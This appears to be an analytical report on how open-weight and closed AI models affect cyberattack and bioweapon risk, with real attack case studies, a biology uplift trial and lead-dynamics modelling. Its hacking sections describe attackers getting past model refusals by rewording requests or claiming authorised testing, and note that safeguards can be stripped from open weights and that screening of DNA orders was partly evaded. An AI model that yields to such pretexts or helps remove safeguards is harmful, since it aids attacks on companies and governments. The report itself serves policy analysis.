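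When it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old. Axios lists the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, and widely used VMware and Apache software among the projects affected. Glasswing's participants may have already reported some of these flaws. Even so, four months of searching with a stronger model had evidently left flaws in the most heavily used software. Mozilla's engineers said in the spring that they had not found all the hidden flaws in Firefox.

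Publishing a fix creates a second kind of exposure, because attackers can study it to learn what was broken and then target machines that have not installed it. The time between publishing a fix and getting it to users is called the *patch gap*. Three weeks after the Mythos announcement, Chmura (2026) warned in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would probably increase. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn many published fixes into working attacks, and that Anthropic's public models could also do so, though less often, with their safeguards off.

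By October an open-weight model could write working exploits for Firefox. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. They also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Google Chrome, and failed. They reported another flaw to Mozilla, which the attacks on the most recent versions had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.

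This result seriously weakens the case for Mozilla's optimism in April. Firefox was probably the best-documented success of the preparation window, yet half a year later a downloadable model could still break into it for the price of a laptop. The April work may still have made the attacks harder and more expensive. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall, but they recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which may still be too slow when the model needed less than two days.

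Most organisations are in a worse position than a browser maker because they depend on other people's software and install updates when they can. The developer jyn thinks AI can now find and repair flaws across the industry, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part that remains.

### Restricting access or preparing for the spread

Anthropic argues that restricting access gives defenders time to fix flaws before criminals can use them. AISI adds that developers can improve a closed model's safeguards after a failure, but cannot recall open weights. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI says that the industry should not openly release dangerous abilities at all, because hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

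Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He argues that routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model and that users can strip the safeguards from an open one. Safeguards on closed models do not solve the problem either, because legitimate security testers and criminals make the same requests. One hacker who broke into at least 14 companies told the models that he had permission. Uren therefore argues that governments should worry less about safeguards and export bans and more about securing their own and private systems, to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

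Uren wrote this on 26 June, ten days after GLM-5.2 came out, and he was premature about Mythos itself. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. About nine weeks later, GLM-5.3 had closed most of the gap. The debate was not moot for anyone who used those nine weeks to repair software. But Uren was right about where things were heading, and a policy that takes a year to write would have arrived after those weeks had passed.

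Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a model people can run privately, without a company monitoring its use, could help with most of the many jobs involved in organised crime and state-backed hacking. A stronger model that only vetted defenders can use doesn't help criminals with any of them. The threat from Mythos therefore came mostly from the models that would follow it.

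In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks, is a better investment than restriction. Controls on nuclear weapons could work, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. But the techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals match the frontier within months. Restriction also depends on a single barrier, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. The damage would then be greater if nobody had prepared.

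Earlier security tools offer a partly reassuring comparison. Programs that find flaws by bombarding software with random inputs have outperformed humans for years and are free to download. They mostly helped defenders, who had the same tools as attackers and knew their own systems better. But Mozilla's engineers found that AI models caught flaws those programs had missed, and Anthropic points out that turning a fix into an attack used to require scarce expertise. Finding flaws helps the software's owner, but a tool that also writes the attack removes the need for the skill that used to keep most criminals out.

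Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change will be rough and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face real risks. They want these organisations, as well as technology companies, to have AI-assisted security testing, and they want experts to be rewarded for reporting flaws in non-commercial products as well as commercial ones. They consider Glasswing important but insufficient, and concede that restricting access may help in the short run. They therefore disagree with Anthropic less about Glasswing than about whether governments should build on it with licences and bans.

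Resilience is also difficult in practice because thousands of organisations must spend money and change their habits, and the American government, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, has a poor record of coordinating that kind of effort. Restriction needs only a few companies to act. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without needing a new law, and the programme gave defenders about five months.

Restricting models can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face, American models refused to help its staff investigate, so the staff used GLM-5.2 instead. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that such models are expensive and hard to get. If researchers can find most flaws without a restricted model, it gives its users a smaller head start than its reputation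 suggests. Mozilla's jump from about 25 fixes a month to 423 suggests that the models made a large difference for Firefox, at least, although Mozilla also credits its new testing system.

The strongest reason to doubt that restriction can last is that it does not cover the models that matter most. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking ability of frontier models reportedly leaves out open models, and extending it would still not bind a company in Beijing. An American rule against publishing dangerous weights would not have stopped or delayed Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3.

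## Cyberattacks carried out with models below the frontier, 2025–2026

Records of how hackers have used AI models in real attacks, rather than how the models perform in tests, come mostly from attackers' own mistakes and from the AI companies whose services they used. In the best-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026, no attacker is known to have had the strongest hacking model of the time, and some victims were so easy to break into that a weaker model might have been enough.

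### A low-skilled hacker and at least 14 companies

A careless attacker left an unusually complete record of his work on a server he had taken over and was using to launch attacks. The server's owner copied his files before cleaning the machine, and OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses them. The files include more than 1,000 sessions with AI coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex, and document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

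The attacker had little hacking skill. Uren notes that he edited his CV on the hijacked server, revealing that he was a young man living in Addis Ababa. His requests were often vague, and Claude filled in the gaps, from finding weak points to collecting the data. Across all the sessions, Codex flagged one policy violation and Claude flagged nine, but he got past each one by rewording the request. His copy of Claude was stolen from a software developer whose server was broken into on 2 February 2026 and copied in full two weeks later.

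The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, and GPT-5.2-Codex, from the GPT-5.2 family released in December. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger successors in February, so he was probably about one generation behind the best models on sale for most of his campaign.

A stronger model might have got the attacker into more companies, but his main difficulty seems to have come after the break-ins. He had Claude rank his victims by what their data might be worth. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that most of the refusals came at this stage, and that the logs contain no confirmation that he made any money. Selling stolen data or extorting a company takes contacts and experience, which a better coding agent would not have given him.

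OALABS thinks a less restrictive model such as Kimi could have done the same work, and Uren names Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines. Neither tested this. The closest evidence comes from AISI's simulated company network, where the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 did. Someone starting in the summer of 2026 could therefore probably have repeated the campaign without any AI company being able to see it.

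### Taiwan: open agent software, unknown model

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream published its analysis of an intrusion into an Asian government's systems. It had found 1,395 files that the attackers had left exposed online. A person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the target was Taiwan, according to Paganini (2026), *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems in 12 waves over about four days in early July, broke into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

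The press disagreed about what kind of AI the attackers used. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes eight open-source AI models. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* also opens by mentioning open-source models, but the only components it names are Hermes and OpenClaw. Both are agent frameworks, software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps, and they can be used with open-weight or closed models.

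TechRadar's "eight models" look like a misreading of eight agents, which could all have run on the same model. TechRadar itself quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who describes up to eight sub-agents working at once. He also says that Dream's report does not identify the model, so it remains unknown, although the agent software was open.

The attackers got past refusals by presenting the operation as an authorised security test. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed would not have required this pretext, so they probably used either a closed model or an unmodified open-weight one, though this is weak evidence.

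The size of the breach is uncertain. Vectra AI, a security company, notes that the counts come from the attackers' own files, and that Dream's spokesperson told a journalist there was no evidence of a confirmed breach of the organisation's systems. That is hard to reconcile with Dream's reference to "confirmed, real-world compromises", quoted by CyberScoop. Dream did check for itself that 84 of the 85 accounts gave access to a further internal system. Taiwan's digital ministry would not confirm details when the story broke. The files suggest that the operator worked in mainland written Chinese, but they do not show that the Chinese government was behind the attack.

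The attackers would not have needed a better model for what they are known to have achieved. Hogue-Spears says every confirmed way in was a familiar failure, such as guessable passwords. The agents also searched for unknown flaws, but none of their findings led to a confirmed break-in.

The agents moved on to a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies. SecurityBrief Asia says the agents moved into those organisations, but in the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that they scanned them for weaknesses. A model as good as Claude Mythos Preview might have got further, depending on how well those organisations had secured their systems.

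*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, from the security firm Hunt.io, describes another attack that month, largely driven by the same Hermes software. Hunt.io caught it in progress between 9 and 13 July. The operator had compromised several systems on the ministry's network.

Dream says that building such an operation takes more than running a model, and credits the attackers with careful work on how the agents coordinated and chose between targets. That work can spread as easily as a model, because anyone who obtains the finished software can run it with whichever model is best at the time.

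### Binance: the victim's AI

In the largest theft of the period, on 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, an exchange where customers trade and store it. The attackers did not need AI. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report, which traces the attack back to June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the attackers had learned who his colleagues were.

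In September the attackers posed as a recruiter and approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several rounds of interviews, they got malicious software onto his computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's own internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' systems. Nine days later they began emptying the exchange's wallets, the first five in four minutes. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies the accusation.

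Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the victim's AI was new in the attack, and says of the other steps that "none of it required a model."

The Binance attackers could still have used a chatbot to write to the engineer or prepare for the interviews without anyone finding out. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another North Korean group that specialises in posing as corporate recruiters. In late 2025 it used Google's Gemini to research defence and security companies, including their technical jobs and salaries.

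A frontier model probably would not have changed the outcome much, though it might have shortened the five months of preparation. The internal tool was presumably useful because of what it could reach inside Binance, and a more capable model outside the company would not have had that access.

### How adoption creates targets

An AI tool that can read a company's files and act on its systems is more useful than one that cannot, both to the company and to an intruder. If Ding is right that national power comes from using a technology widely, the countries that gain most from AI will also have the most such tools for attackers to take over.

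Companies also leak information into AI services. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that one in 31 prompts sent by employees from corporate networks carried a high risk of exposing sensitive data, and that the average employee sent 69 prompts a month. At those rates, 1,000 employees would send about 2,200 risky prompts a month. Check Point sells security products, and its figure measures the opportunity for theft more than actual harm.

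Stolen AI accounts are valuable to attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of extortionists who stole AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some hackers seemed to be using companies' compromised AI accounts instead of paying for their own.

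A stolen account saves the attacker money and hides their identity. The AI company sees activity from an established customer, and if it bans the account, the attacker can move on to another. This weakens the case for relying on vetted access to the strongest models, because every vetted organisation has accounts that attackers could steal.

### What the AI companies have recorded

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models.

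It is easy to read too much into these cases, because some of the attackers were using nearly the best model in existence rather than an older one. Until April, Opus models were among the best at hacking that anyone had. Attackers could not buy Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 went on sale only in June, with safeguards against hacking.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and through it took data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators.

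*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

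The method limits what this rise can show. Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, rather than a random sample, and they concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether the attack would succeed.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About two thirds had the model write malicious software, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. Although models improved quickly that year, few attackers gave them the long, multi-stage work at which open-weight models lag furthest behind. For most of these users, the gap between a mid-tier model and the best one would have mattered less than test scores suggest.

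### Skill, software and the choice of model

Guru and colleagues found that attackers' technical skill poorly predicted the rest of their risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The highest-scoring user was a suspected Chinese state group whose campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It used no wider a range of methods than dozens of medium-risk accounts, but it stood out for the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another.

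Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, studied chat logs and files that attackers had accidentally exposed online and found that skill still mattered. Novices could produce malicious tools that technically worked but struggled to improve or fix them, while experts built systems that surprised the researchers. In one middling case, a French-speaking operator listed 9,180 internet-connected machines and collected data from 54 of them, about 0.6%.

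The two findings are compatible because Talos judged what people achieved, while Anthropic scored how dangerous their use of the model looked. A novice who asks Claude to help with a live break-in can get a high score and still fail. If Talos is right, a better model might help a novice less than an expert, unless it can also supply the judgement the novice lacks. The case of the Addis Ababa hacker suggests that models had already begun to supply some of that judgement.

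Google reported in February that state groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia were using Gemini to research targets, write deceptive messages and fix code, but that none had achieved a breakthrough that changed the nature of the threat. The technology site Virtual Uncle gives a second-hand account of a more advanced case reported by Google, in which criminals used AI agents to find a previously unknown flaw and build an attack on it. Google discovered the preparations before the criminals could use the attack. Models improved most in 2026 at finding new flaws, so Google's assessment of late 2025 will probably become outdated quickly.

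### Why closed models dominate the record

Nearly all of this evidence concerns closed models, partly because of who collects it. Anthropic can see activity on its own servers and Google can see what people ask Gemini, but no company is in a position to notice when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Talos depends on logs that applications such as Claude Code and Codex leave on a computer, so its sample also leans towards cloud services.

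A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 attackers use AI, 60 with closed models and 40 with downloaded open ones. If AI companies catch half of the first group and researchers happen to find one in twenty of the second, the public record will contain 30 attackers with closed models and 2 with open ones. Closed models would then account for 94% of known cases but only 60% of real ones.

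The record also over-represents careless attackers. OALABS, Dream and Hunt.io all based their findings on files that someone had left exposed. Check Point first took VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware, for the work of a team over many months. It learned otherwise only because the developer had also exposed his files, which showed that he had built the first working version alone in about a week with a commercial AI coding tool. Check Point warns that more capable attackers leave fewer traces.

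These biases do not account for everything, because criminals themselves say they prefer closed models. Check Point read their forums in January and February 2026 and found many people trying to run their own models to avoid bans and monitoring. Most were disappointed, quoting costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and complaining that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was more trouble than it was worth. Google also found that Xanthorox, an underground service that advertised an independent model, ran on commercial ones.

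This counts against the idea that open-weight models were already the main danger in early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the end of the year, because two of the models that Check Point saw forum users installing date from 2023, and GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out after Check Point had finished reading the forums. At least one attacker has since benefited from switching models. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking operator who moved to an uncensored model after the first one refused to continue. The uncensored model then helped the operator break into apps and copy the records of more than 1,300 users.

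Most attackers have had little reason to follow this example, because closed models rarely refuse for long. The Addis Ababa hacker met ten objections in more than 1,000 sessions, and Talos found that claiming permission was usually enough to get a model to comply. If AI companies make their models better at refusing, more attackers will have a reason to download a model, and the companies could then record less misuse even if the total stayed the same.

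### Serious losses, but no catastrophe yet

Binance absorbed the loss rather than passing it to customers. Its *Security Incident Update* promised to cover all losses from its own funds, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that it had replaced 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. According to Constantin, the exchange and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, by 3 November.

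In attacks where AI carried out much of the operation, the known harm is mostly stolen information and extortion. One ShinyHunters break-in exposed millions of payment card records, and another reached an airline's systems holding data on tens of millions of passengers. Some attackers have come closer to physical damage. ShinyHunters claimed it could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. AI Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, reports that Iranian hackers are suspected of using AI against infrastructure in the United States and Britain.

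There are at least two possible reasons why nothing worse happened. Attackers may have been unable to cause a catastrophe with the models they had, or most may not have wanted to, since criminals want money and spies want to stay hidden. If they lacked the motive, the spread of stronger models would mainly bring more theft and spying. The record is less reassuring if they lacked the ability, because nearly all of it predates the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026. The Binance theft came later, but its planners started in June and relied more on patience than on any model of their own.

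## Biology: what an older model adds for a novice

Several cases from 2026 showed that an AI agent can carry out most of a hacking attack by itself. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work with living material, and a person still has to do most of that by hand. Biology is therefore a good test of whether wide access to a model below some level of ability adds any catastrophic risk.

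### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

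The AI group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then sold, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off, so the participants got about as much help as someone using an open-weight model of the same ability.

The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. The other two tested basic measuring skills. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

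| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the core set | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if the models made no difference. Only the last row falls below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it is weak evidence because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons.

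AI did seem to help people get started. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. AI was less helpful for assembling DNA. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things, because the models often produced wrong sequences and suggested wrong materials.

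Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches more than reading about it. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

### What the trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core set. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

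The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group finished, this corresponds to a range from under 2% to about 17% of AI users finishing. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable 40% of novices to finish in eight weeks, but it does not rule out that they doubled a small chance of finishing.

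Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more precise answer. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The effect of a 1.4-fold increase depends on the baseline risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 hostile novices each have a one-in-a-million chance, without AI, of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. AI would then raise the expected number of epidemics from 0.01 to 0.014, adding about 4,000 expected deaths. But if novices have no chance because they cannot get the materials, a 1.4-fold increase leaves the risk at zero. The risk would then rise only if a model could supply whatever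 they lacked.

The trial's tasks were in some ways easier than an attacker's would be, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to join the steps into one project. But participants also had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions, which made the work harder. One of the two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body that leading AI companies set up. It had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before they began.

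The trial is especially useful for judging mid-tier models because the models it used are now mid-tier. The strongest model OpenAI added during the trial was GPT-5, and CAISI found in April 2026 that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. The spread of models at that level probably added little risk from novices. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that newer models could do.

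### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have become more worried about later models. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two levels of chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower level, *CB-1*, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher level, *CB-2*, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

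CB-1 is mainly about how much a model helps novices, and CB-2 about how much it helps organisations that already have money and trained staff. Wide access matters more for CB-1 because novices far outnumber well-funded weapons teams.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has, as a precaution, treated its recent models as if they do. The CB-1 classification therefore does not mean that Anthropic has seen novices succeed with the model.

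Some of the evidence behind that caution comes from written tests. On one set of virology questions, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Such scores are a poor guide to what a novice can do, as the trial shows. Mid-2025 models already beat experts on some biology benchmarks, yet their users were no more likely to finish the core tasks.

In June, Anthropic reached a milder verdict on a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5, judging that it would give only limited help to attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons. Anthropic was less sure about attackers with relevant expertise.

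The frontier matters most at the higher threshold, CB-2. When Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic judged that it had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model rarely has new ideas, judges strategy poorly, misjudges how certain it should be, and makes mistakes that only experts tend to catch.

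Anthropic's testers found that users who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught its errors, while other users carried them into their later work. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, teams of trained biologists from other specialities who used the model did almost as well as specialists. A strong model seems to help a biologist move into a neighbouring field much more than it helps a beginner.

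In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise in which expert teams used the model and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders still thought that repeating the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. Mowshowitz also objects, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the definition of CB-2 had narrowed to replacing scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help create a new weapon.

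The *Review of the CB Risk Determination* for Mythos 5.1 reaches the same conclusion as Anthropic from the public evidence, but criticises how few experts Anthropic's assessment relied on. Fewer than ten may have taken part, only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and Anthropic reported no outside check of this part of its assessment.

### When open models might reach the same level

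If biology followed the general access lag of three to four months, open models equivalent to Opus 5.5 would arrive between late December 2026 and late January 2027. With the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI found for hacking, they would arrive in late March or April.

By one measure, open-weight models at the CB-1 level may already exist. In Raschka's comparison, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the general score of Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, and found that Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly in biology. But a general score is weak evidence of ability in laboratory work, and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers have not seen.

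The lag may be shorter in biology than in hacking, at least for knowledge. In CAISI's testing, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. On building software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

A small test by working biologists supports this. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes asking several models how a harmless technique for preparing patient samples works. A molecular biologist, Joshua Quick, gave 85% to the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75% to Claude Opus 5's. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The test used one question and one grader, so it shows only that open models can sometimes match closed ones at explaining the literature.

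Practical ability could take longer to spread. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for hacking, and a computer can check within minutes whether a software attack works. An experiment with living cells takes days or weeks and can fail for reasons that nobody records, so developers cannot train a model on laboratory work in the same way. Developers also have an obvious market for a model that finds software flaws but no obvious market for one that helps make weapons, though drug companies will pay for many of the same skills.

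### Safeguards on models that anyone can download

Developers of closed models usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that check conversations and can block them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals, and can remove them.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in July with a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered them much more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known tricks for getting past refusals often made its answers less detailed, so its training had some effect. The test measured whether a model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI regards the results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and did not try to remove the model's refusals.

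The separate filters can make a large difference. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's latest flagship model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with the filters off rarely refused a hazardous test task, while the versions with full safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that also refused every time. OpenAI could not have replaced the early version if it had released it openly.

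Closed models' safeguards also vary over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that the same model can respond differently to the same questions on different days. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

Strict filters also hinder defensive work in biology. Claude Opus 5.5 refused Quick's harmless question on biosecurity grounds, while every open model in the test answered it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so it is hard to block one without blocking the other. Anthropic therefore lets vetted biomedical organisations apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. Researchers who cannot pass the vetting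 have a good reason to use an open model, which gives developers a reason to keep improving open models at biology.

### Skill, materials and people who already have both

A novice with a downloaded model would still need a laboratory, equipment and materials, all of which Hong and colleagues provided. Companies that make DNA to order also screen customers' orders. Mythos 5.1 could design orders that evaded some of this screening, but not reliably, and Anthropic doubts that its test shows whether the results would work. Better screening protects against users of both open and closed models, whereas filters on a closed model protect only against that model's users.

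Trained scientists face fewer of these obstacles. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users Anthropic blocked in September over possible weapons work were scientists. Anthropic also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A more capable model could save scientists like these months of work, and the trial of novices provides almost no evidence of how much it would help them.

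Automation could eventually reduce the need for practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a Sequitur Research test of how much laboratory work OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can do alone, using harmless organisms in a simulation. Simulated experiments leave out the physical handling of cells and liquids. If robots took over that handling, a novice's lack of skill would be much less of a safeguard, and a model's ability to plan experiments and detect its own errors would matter more.

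## Automated AI research and loss of control at the leading laboratories

In hacking, models that anyone can download came close to the April frontier within five months. The strongest argument that the frontier matters most is about AI research. Leading laboratories use their best models, including some they have not released, to help build the next ones. If this speeds up their research, a laboratory that starts a few months ahead could extend its lead every month, using models that few outsiders have seen.

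### How a small lead could grow

Suppose two laboratories have been improving their models at the same pace, and one is four months ahead. The leader then starts using AI in its research and doubles its pace, while the follower's pace stays the same. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, and the follower makes 12 months' worth. The lead grows to 4 + 24 − 12 = 16 months, which is how long the follower would need at its own pace to reach the leader's level at the end of that year.

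The usual way of measuring access lag would show only half of this. Epoch AI and Raschka look back to the date when the leader was at the follower's present level. In the example, the leader began the year eight months' worth of progress short of that level and covered the distance in four months, so it got there eight months ago. The result also depends on the follower's pace:

| Leader's pace (old pace = 1) | Follower's pace | Lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag measured by looking back |
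|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 months |
| 1.4 | 1 | 8.8 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 months |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 months |

In the last row, the measured lag has halved, but the follower is no closer in ability than at the start. A short lag is therefore less reassuring when progress is fast.

Followers can use AI in their research too. If a laboratory's pace depended only on how good its models were, a follower four months behind would speed up just as the leader had and stay four months behind, although the difference in ability would widen as both accelerated. For the lead to grow in months, the leader needs an advantage that the follower cannot get by waiting, such as more chips or methods it keeps secret. Selling its best model makes this harder, because rivals can train on the model's outputs.

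The best-known argument that a lead at the frontier could be decisive is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years, after which laboratories could run vast numbers of AI researchers at once and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought this would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and that a lead of a year or two in it could give a country as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He therefore wanted American laboratories to guard their methods. When he wrote, there was very little evidence that AI had sped up any laboratory's research.

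### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

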